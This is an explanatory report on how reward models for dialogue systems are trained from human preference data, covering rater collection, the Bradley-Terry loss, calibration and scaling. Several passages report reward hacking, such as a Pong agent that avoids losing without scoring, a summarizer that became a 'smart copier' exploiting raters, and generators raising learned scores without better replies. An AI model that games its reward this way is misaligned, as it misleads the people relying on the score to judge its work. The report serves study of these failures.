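# Reward Models Learned from Human Preferences in Dialogue Systems: How They Work and Where They Mislead

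## What a reward model is and how dialogue systems came to use one

A reward model is a program that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns one number. Developers fit it to human judgements so that replies people prefer get higher numbers, then use those numbers to train the chatbot that writes the replies. They use this method because nobody can write a formula for a good reply. A formula can count words or detect banned phrases, but it cannot distinguish sound advice from plausible bad advice. People who see two replies side by side, however, can usually say which is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful for such intuitions, which are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

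The chatbots in this report are language models, neural networks that estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. To write, a model picks a token according to those estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns to make the estimates in pre-training, when it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm corrects its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, after each batch of errors. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters and a pre-training set of 1.56 trillion words. The user's text is called the prompt, and the text the model writes after it is the reply.

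A model that predicts web pages well may still give poor replies. A question on a web page may well be followed by five more questions, and the model may continue a user's question the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes invented facts and ignored instructions to this mismatch between predicting web pages and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

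Fine-tuning narrows the gap by training the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as replies that people have written. But the model is still only predicting text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out two remaining faults. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate all the human examples, including the poor ones.

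Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The program tries something and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program's parameters to make high-reward behavior more likely. In a video game the reward can be the score, but a conversation has no score, so a reward model provides the reward instead.

### The loop in one example

Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the difference between an adequate answer and a good one with the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to throw a ball.

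1. The generator, meaning the language model that writes the replies (papers call it the policy), produces two replies to the same prompt. They differ because it picks tokens partly at random. One reply tells the user to pick the ball up and throw it. The other explains how to hold the ball, how to swing the arm and when to let go.
2. A rater, the person whose judgement becomes training data, reads both and picks the second. The two replies and the choice make up a preference pair.
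3. Developers collect thousands of preference pairs and train the reward model until, as often as possible, the preferred reply in a pair gets the higher score. The reward model usually starts life as a copy of a language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
4. The generator writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty holds the generator near the reference model, which is the generator as it stood before steering.

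Developers can then return to the first step with the improved generator. Nobody reads the replies in the fourth step, which makes the method affordable but also causes most of its problems, because the reward model's scores replace a rater's judgment of those replies.

### Scores for telephone systems

Dialogue researchers were fitting scores to users' opinions long before modern chatbots existed. Systems in the 1990s answered telephone calls about train times, and researchers found it hard to judge which of two systems was better. In one comparison, a system that asked callers to confirm each detail completed more requests than one that did not, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers could not tell whether completing more requests mattered more than keeping conversations short.

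In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' own ratings settle the question. The evaluator measures each conversation, asks the user afterwards how satisfied they were, and runs a linear regression to find the weights that best predict satisfaction:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

κ measures task success as how often the caller and the system exchanged the right information, corrected for chance. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of turns, and $\mathcal{N}$ puts all the measures on a common scale. In a worked example with invented data for sixteen callers, the regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. It excluded the total number of utterances, which was correlated with the number of repair utterances. *Empirically Evaluating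 an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that for real calls to a system named TOOT, the best predictors were speech recognition quality, task success and elapsed time, in that order.

Once the evaluator has the weights, the formula can predict users' survey answers, so the surveys can stop. A reward model likewise replaces people's judgments with predictions of them. Walker and colleagues were right to urge caution about applying a formula to other systems or tasks. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a PARADISE formula fitted to novices' conversations could not predict experienced users' ratings.

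PARADISE only graded systems. Walker took the step from grading to training in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (first published in 2000), a study of ELVIS, which read people's email to them over the telephone. ELVIS had to choose, for instance, whether to lead the caller step by step or wait for instructions. It made these choices at random through 219 conversations with 73 people. Walker then fitted a PARADISE formula to the results and used it as the reward, and the algorithm settled on leading the caller. Six new users were more satisfied with the resulting system than the first group had been, though with only 18 test conversations the difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

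The formula behind this result was rough. It accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and one of its four weights has a strange sign, so predicted satisfaction rises with the share of utterances that ELVIS rejected as not understood. This is probably because another term, recognition quality, already reflected those rejections. By itself, though, the rejection term would reward a system for failing to understand its callers.

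PARADISE also requires a measure of whether the caller's task succeeded. Researchers can check this in an experiment, where they set the task, but they don't know what real callers wanted. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore asked the callers in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Their system gave out information about Cambridge restaurants by telephone, and at the end of a call it could ask whether the caller had found everything they were looking for. The system gained 20 points for a success and lost one point for each turn. A reward model estimated the probability of success from the conversation, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system asked the caller only when the uncertainty was high. The reward model started with no ratings and learned from live callers while the dialogue system was being trained on its estimates.

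The system needed to ask callers about 150 questions over 850 conversations. In the later part of training, callers reported success in 90.9% of conversations, against 87.1% for a system that asked every time and treated every answer as correct. Su and colleagues thought the reward model helped by treating careless answers as noise. But in the conversations where training relied on the model's prediction, callers had marked 204 as failures, and the model classified only 52% of these correctly. It rewarded the rest as successes. By then most conversations were going well, and the model had few failures to learn from.

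### From ratings to comparisons

Su and colleagues knew that people are better at comparing things than at giving absolute scores, but they did not use comparisons because asking users to rank pairs of dialogues seemed too expensive for real applications.

Work unrelated to dialogue weakened that objection the following year. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a neural network fitted to the answers provided the reward. In under an hour, a simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but very hard to demonstrate or describe in a formula. People gave feedback on less than 1%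 of what the programs did. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

However, the researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The program was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

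In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They built the reward model from GPT-2 itself, so it started with what GPT-2 had learned about text and needed few human judgements. For the simple stylistic task of continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

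The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the generator had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and some seem to have treated a copied sentence as a quick sign that the summary was accurate.

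Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with the raters, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and repeatedly checking whether their choices matched the researchers' own. The data set grew to nearly 65,000 comparisons. For this task at least, training on careful judgements improved the summaries more than using a larger model. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

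### The assistants of 2022

Summarising has a fairly clear standard. Open conversation does not, and four systems described in 2022 dealt with that in different ways.

LaMDA was the furthest from the loop above. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply, taken by itself, was sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Models fitted to these labels then removed unsafe candidates and ranked the rest before the user saw a reply. LaMDA used neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning, so its scoring models are related to reward models but are not reward models in the strict sense. Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the need to score more than one quality with a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% for sensibleness, which is better than some large dialogue models.

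InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, extended this approach to a wider range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people using OpenAI's models. The prompts covered stories, brainstorming, rewriting and questions, and only 8.4% were chat. A team of 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked the model's outputs. Contractors then preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues said they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

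Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had people judge replies while chatting with the model. At each turn, a person saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it. Helpfulness and harmlessness had separate data sets. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the generator roughly once a week and gave raters the new version, so that the judgements covered the latest model's replies. They mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

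*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant whose developers broke good dialogue into written rules, such as a rule against pretending to be human, and asked raters about each rule separately. The reward models for these judgements take both the rule and the reply as input. Sparrow also showed raters evidence from outside sources so that they could check its factual claims. The evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time.

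### Checkable rewards and learned scores in 2026

Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing used for language models, but in mathematics and programming the reward no longer comes from human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as the standard in these fields, where a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. Training can continue much longer with such a check than with a learned score, because a generator tends eventually to raise the learned score without writing better replies.

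Most conversation offers nothing comparable to check. One alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a second language model applies to each reply. Some developers, including DeepSeek, have adopted rubrics to avoid using preference models. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while people's choices can convey information that is hard to put into words. They also cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating chatbot replies, even with a shared rubric. They have a stake in the argument, since their paper proposes a way to make preference models safer to train against. But they also use one themselves, training a counselling chatbot with a reward model that reflects clinical psychologists' judgements, on a task where no program can look up the right answer.

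## Collecting human judgements of replies

A reward model learns only from the replies that raters compared and what they could express on the rating form. The 2022 data collection by Bai and colleagues is a good example to follow because they published their screens, their instructions and an account of what went wrong.

### One collection, step by step

A worker types a question, an editing request or any other text-only task into a chat window, and the model gives two replies. The worker picks the more helpful and honest one using a row of eight buttons, which range from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. The conversation continues from the chosen reply and typically produces about four comparisons.

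The instructions included examples. In one, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. A reply that quotes $317 is terrible, because the assistant cannot look up prices. The best reply admits this, recommends a search engine and guesses at a few hundred dollars. A reply that only declines to help is honest but less useful. Workers were also told to check facts, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

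Workers produced the harmlessness data by red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, on a very similar screen. They picked the more harmful reply, which let them carry an attack through to the end but later made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless.

The base set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all between replies from a model not yet steered by a reward model. Bai and colleagues then fitted a first reward model and used it for best-of-n sampling, drawing n replies (usually 16) and keeping the one with the highest score. This stage added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for red-teaming. The final weeks of regular retraining added 22,000 for helpfulness and none for red-teaming. This brought the totals to about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for red-teaming, and almost all the comparisons between replies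 improved with a reward model were about helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and about 20 of them supplied some 80% of the judgements. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations rather than by their choices between replies, because they expected people who wrote well and raised interesting topics to judge well too. When the researchers later judged some of the same pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

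That figure may partly reflect difficult choices rather than careless work. Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review one another's conversations, and people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to choose between.

### What the label leaves out

The workers had eight buttons, but the reward model's training data recorded only which side they chose. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. They had told workers to press a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or equally bad, so the data contain few examples of replies that should score the same. Ties can be useful in training. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025) describes a project that counted each tie as half a preference for each reply.

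The label does not show why the worker chose a reply or whether that reply was any good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both replies may be wrong.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that the most fundamental information missing from a record of which replies won is how strongly people preferred them. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, though the first did far more good. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only a record of which replies won can always find the model its developer would prefer.

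Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how much better one reply is than another from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model estimates that the two differences are equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This test favours the model trained on amounts, since it was trained on the kind of data it had to predict, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, asking raters how strongly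 they prefer a reply seems worthwhile if it adds so little time.

### Forms of judgement

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as less prone to bias and inconsistency than ratings, and generally easier to give. But each comparison carries little information, so a reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong property of the winning reply.

Ranking several replies at once yields more comparisons per reply read than judging separate pairs. A rater who ranks four replies implicitly makes six comparisons, and InstructGPT's developers trained on every pair in each ranking. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes rankings as about as easy to collect as single comparisons, which is probably truer of short replies than of long ones. A ranking still doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one reply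 to another, or why.

A rating needs only one reply. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider the simplest kind, thumbs up or thumbs down, which can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison. These ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones but are poor at ordering items of similar quality, and people may mean different things by a thumbs-up. To pick the best few of many candidates, Goldberger and Rudi suggest relying on ratings early and shifting to comparisons as the strong candidates emerge.

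Ratings also depend on whether raters see a reply alone or beside another. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored replies from 1 to 7 in both formats, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent for 58% of 500 pairs. Random choices between two replies would agree half the time, so some of the inconsistency presumably comes from pairs that tied in only one format. The paper's explanation is that raters look at different qualities when they see two replies together.

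In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants rate replies on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. A slider captures strength of preference. Researchers can also convert ratings into a ranking, but they can't recover ratings from a ranking. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating replies takes more thought than choosing between them, and that different people's scores are harder to compare.

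Written comments can supply raters' reasons for their choices. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters justified every choice in a sentence or two. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has explanations for 44% of choices. Writing takes time, though, and a standard reward model trained on preference pairs does not use the text. Corrections are easier to use. Bai and colleagues let some workers edit replies, then stored each edited version as preferred to the original.

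Users of a finished product give feedback without being paid, but they give it for their own reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions, which are sparse but easy to interpret and correlated with longer-term satisfaction. It also says that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes". *WildReward* (2026) reports that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, so their complaints could teach a reward model to penalise correct refusals.

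In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five user signals while developing Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples. The signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were and flagged needless refusals, repetitive stock phrasing and replies that contradicted the character's description.

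Lambert estimates that a small contract with a supplier of human judgements costs about $500,000 and covers perhaps six weeks of deliveries. He expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

### Prompts, candidates and raters

Dataset designers also have to decide what the conversations are about, which replies to compare and who judges them. The PRISM, Community Alignment and HelpSteer3-Preference datasets, all open to other researchers, differ in these choices.

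| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 surveyed; about 1,400 in the conversation data | 3,603 | Over 6,400 |
| Location | Born in 75 countries; all English speakers | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 77 countries or regions |
| Prompts | Raters' own | Set prompts and raters' own | Logs of real chatbot use |
| Candidates | Up to four at first, drawn from 21 models; then two from the winner | Four per turn | Two, from different models in a pool of 17 |
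| Judgement | Hidden 1–100 slider | Best of four | Six-step scale, or "neither valid" |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons | 40,476 samples |

The dataset sizes are in different units. A choice of the best of four replies counts as one comparison in Community Alignment but yields three preference pairs for training a reward model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, extracted about 57,900 pairs from PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations.

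The choice of prompts determines which topics the judgements cover. To elicit disagreement, Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on anything, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Wang and colleagues wanted harder and more varied tasks, and over half their samples involve science, programming or languages other than English. They also removed potentially unsafe prompts and replies, so a reward model trained only on their data would get few, if any, examples of when to refuse a dangerous request.

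Raters can only express preferences about differences that appear among the candidate replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, raters' choices can't reveal this difference.

To find out how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values. A single instruction to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

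The researchers then trained generators to favour particular values, using PRISM's prompts. The fine-tuned generators beat the originals around 70–90% of the time when the candidate replies were deliberately varied, but at rates close to chance when the candidates were drawn independently. A language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence about human preferences. But it does isolate the effect of the candidates, since nothing else changed. Community Alignment uses the varied method for three of the four replies in each opening turn.

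Developers sometimes reduce variation between replies on purpose. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words, partly so that length would not sway people. A reward model trained on PRISM can therefore learn little about when a long answer is worth reading. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

Candidate replies also become outdated as the model generating them changes. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on data up to November 2024, picked the preferred reply in 62% of pairs from the December batch. After they added that batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 74%. For pairs from live chats, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. This supports Lambert's advice to collect judgements on replies from the model being trained or a closely related one. Most users of public datasets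 can't get such judgements from them.

The choice of raters matters even when a dataset looks broad. PRISM includes samples matched to the British and American censuses, but its raters overall are still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment included a second recruitment wave to find people with less education, and Verhoeven and colleagues detected effects of that wave in reward models trained on the data.

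Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. Raters from one of their two suppliers mostly gave firm verdicts, while verdicts from the other supplier's raters clustered around "slightly better". The suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts.

The published HelpSteer3 labels agree closely with one another, partly because of how Wang and colleagues cleaned them. Three to five people judged each pair of replies. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Comparing the labels with the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported therefore doesn't prove that HelpSteer3 had better raters.

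### When raters cannot see the difference

Careful selection does not help if raters miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may split evenly between two replies because the replies are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people notice. A reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing describes the choice with this equation:

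$$\log\frac{P(\text{first reply chosen})}{P(\text{second reply chosen})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after full consideration. β measures how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is any habitual preference, such as for a familiar format. The choices show only the total on the right-hand side, so a small total could mean a small difference or little attention.

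If attention is the same for every pair and raters have no habitual leanings, the scores shrink but keep their order. Uneven attention can reverse the order. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly the best of three replies, followed by B and then C. With one choice of numbers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Each majority picks the better reply, but if A is slightly better than B, and B is much better than C, far more than 60% should prefer A to C. No set of three scores can match all the percentages, and the best-fitting set puts B above A.

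Collecting more judgements would only measure the same percentages more precisely. Even when uneven attention isn't a problem, halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to establish which of two replies is better.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared models, which left 15,001 votes. Circular patterns that no single set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it.

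A test for circular patterns would also miss cases where all raters overlook the same thing, which are more worrying. If people consistently favour a familiar format, or a reply with an impressive but dead web link, a reward model can fit their choices perfectly. Xing's theory implies that developers should make important differences easier to notice, as Sparrow's developers did by showing raters evidence for its factual claims.

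## Turning comparisons into a score

Raters say which of two replies is better, but a reward model has to give each reply its own score. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is a formula that relates these comparisons to scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same idea in the 1920s to rate players from tournament results.

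Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the method, starts with the simplest version. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Neural networks naturally output numbers that may be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as $e^r$ and lets the score r take any value. The formula becomes:

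$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted share of choices that go to A depends only on the margin, $r_A - r_B$. It is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3.

The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve with different units. A player rated 174 points above an opponent should score about 73%, so one point of reward is worth about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues used this conversion to compare their reward model's predictions with the results of real contests between chatbots.

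### Learning from one choice

Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction was, called the loss. For a preference pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice.

Suppose the current scores are 1 for reply A and 0 for reply B. The reward model then gives A a 73% chance. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, to which the model gave only 27%, the loss is 1.31. The training algorithm then moves both scores in whichever direction reduces the loss:

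| The rater picks | Probability the model gave that choice | Loss | Push on A's score | Push on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.31 | up 0.27 | down 0.27 |
| B | 0.27 | 1.31 | down 0.73 | up 0.73 |

The size of each push on the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the response the person rejected, so the push is larger when the model predicted the wrong choice. The algorithm multiplies the push by a small step size and applies it through the network's parameters, which means one comparison changes the scores very little.

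If 100 raters judged this pair and 73 of them picked A, the upward and downward pushes on A would cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), and the margin would stay at 1. But most pairs in a real dataset have one label. Training on such a pair alone would keep raising the margin, because a bigger margin always lowers the loss. The reward model has to pool many similar pairs to learn that people would split 73 to 27. This helps explain why developers usually go through the data just once, which Lambert describes as a precaution against overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples).

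Some developers have changed the loss to use more of the information raters provide. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted an extra amount from the margin when raters strongly preferred one reply. If that amount is 3, a margin of 1 in favor of the preferred reply gives a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the extra term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. For InstructGPT, OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs in a rater's ranking and processed them together, because treating them as separate examples led to overfitting.

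### The network behind the number

A language model converts the text it has read into a long list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Its last layer then turns h into a value for every token it could write next. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and put in a single vector w, as long as h, that produces one number:

$$r = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$$

In practice, h and w each contain thousands of numbers. With only three, h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (0.4, 0.3, 1) would give a score of 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1. Training adjusts both w and the parameters of the underlying language model, so the network learns which properties of a reply to represent in h and how much each should count.

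The network takes h from the last token because a language model processes text from left to right and has covered the whole reply only at that point. Bai and colleagues added a special token to mark the end of the text and took the score there, which seemed to improve results. Their reward model received the entire conversation but learned to score only the final reply. It scored the two replies in a pair separately, and only the loss combined the two scores.

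After pre-training, Bai and colleagues also trained their reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models on the raters' choices, using a learning rate a tenth as large.

### No zero point

If a developer added 100 to every score, the formula would predict the same choices. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a reply with a negative score need not be bad. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant.

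The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Raters compare two poems about a goldfish, or two answers to a tax question, but never a poem with a tax answer. The loss would stay the same if every poem's score rose by five points and every tax answer's score fell by three. In practice one network scores both, so the constants are not random, but training gives no reason to think that a poem scoring 4 is better than a tax answer scoring 1.

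*InfAlign* (2024) examines how scores vary across prompts for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. For each of ten prompts, the researchers scored 100 replies from the reference model and plotted each score against the reply's rank. The relation varied with the prompt, so a score that would put a reply near the top for one prompt might be unremarkable for another. Developers can use the rank instead, which means the same thing for every prompt. But they have to generate many replies to each prompt to find it, and the rank doesn't show whether the best reply scored slightly or much higher than the next.

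Scores from different reward models need adjusting before they can be compared. Bai and colleagues ran each model on several thousand held-out samples and subtracted its average score from all its scores. This gives the models the same average, though their scores may still be spread differently.

### When to believe a margin

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters pick each reply. For example, among pairs with a margin of 1, raters should have picked the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of pairs the model puts in the right order. A model that gave every reply the same score would predict an even split for every pair. If the replies appeared in random order, those predictions would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which reply was better.

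Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by margin and compared the accuracy in each group with the formula's prediction. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their margins implied.

If a reward model is well calibrated, a developer can use a gain in reward to predict how often people will prefer the new replies. When scores rise by one point, people should choose the new replies about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues added that this holds only for people similar to the raters and for scores in the range they had tested.

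The range matters because reward models are less accurate at comparing good replies. The final reward model, trained on all the data, ordered 74% of pairs correctly when the replies came from a generator that no reward model had steered, 70% when they were winners of best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from generators trained by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suggested that differences between sophisticated replies are subtler, that the data contain fewer examples of them, and that two good replies usually have similar scores. Lower accuracy on pairs with similar scores would not by itself be a calibration fault, since small margins predict it. But the margins also became less reliable at high scores, and steering pushes the generator toward high scores.

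A reward model can also favor the wrong reply by a large margin when a reply is unlike its training examples. In a separate test with human-written replies, Bai and colleagues found three cases where the reward model was confident but wrong. In one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know, while the worse reply is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The model scored the fluent explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues thought this explanation was probably out of distribution, because a researcher had written it and the reward model had trained only on replies written by language models.

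*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces such overconfidence to the single fixed score. A margin of zero could mean that people are evenly divided over two replies, or that the reward model was trained on nothing like them and its scores are guesses. The paper replaces both h and w with probability distributions, so that the reward model can represent disagreement in the data separately from uncertainty due to a lack of data. This distinction seems worth preserving, because collecting more judgements can reduce that uncertainty but cannot remove a real division of opinion.

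Developers can also correct the margins after training. *WildReward*, whose reward models learn from users' reactions, uses a method called Platt scaling:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a \times \text{margin} + b)}}$$

The researchers chose a and b to fit half of a benchmark and tested the result on the other half, where confidence differed from accuracy by less than 3% on average. If a is positive, the correction can change the reward model's confidence but not which reply scores higher, so it cannot make the model better at choosing. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the same a and b would work for other conversations.

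*CHARM* (2025) corrects a different error, in which a reward model systematically overrates replies from particular chatbots. It checks the reward model against human votes from Chatbot Arena. If a chatbot's Elo rating there implies that it should beat another 60% of the time, but the reward model prefers its replies in 80% of cases, that chatbot's scores need to come down. A correction fitted to two chatbots also improved agreement with human votes on other chatbots, which suggests that the overrating has some common cause.

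### More data, larger models and better labels

For helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the number of parameters P and the number of comparisons D:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds only about one percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the size of the model adds about half a point. These gains depend on the kind of data. When Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries instead, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no such simple formula fitted.

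Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used several hundred times as much data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvements came from choosing and correcting the data.

Their process had two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for facts and running code to see if it worked. The researchers trained a reward model, found the kinds of pairs it got wrong and had language models relabel similar ones, with the human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
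2. For the remaining millions, software kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data and with either the best current reward model or the language models acting as judges.

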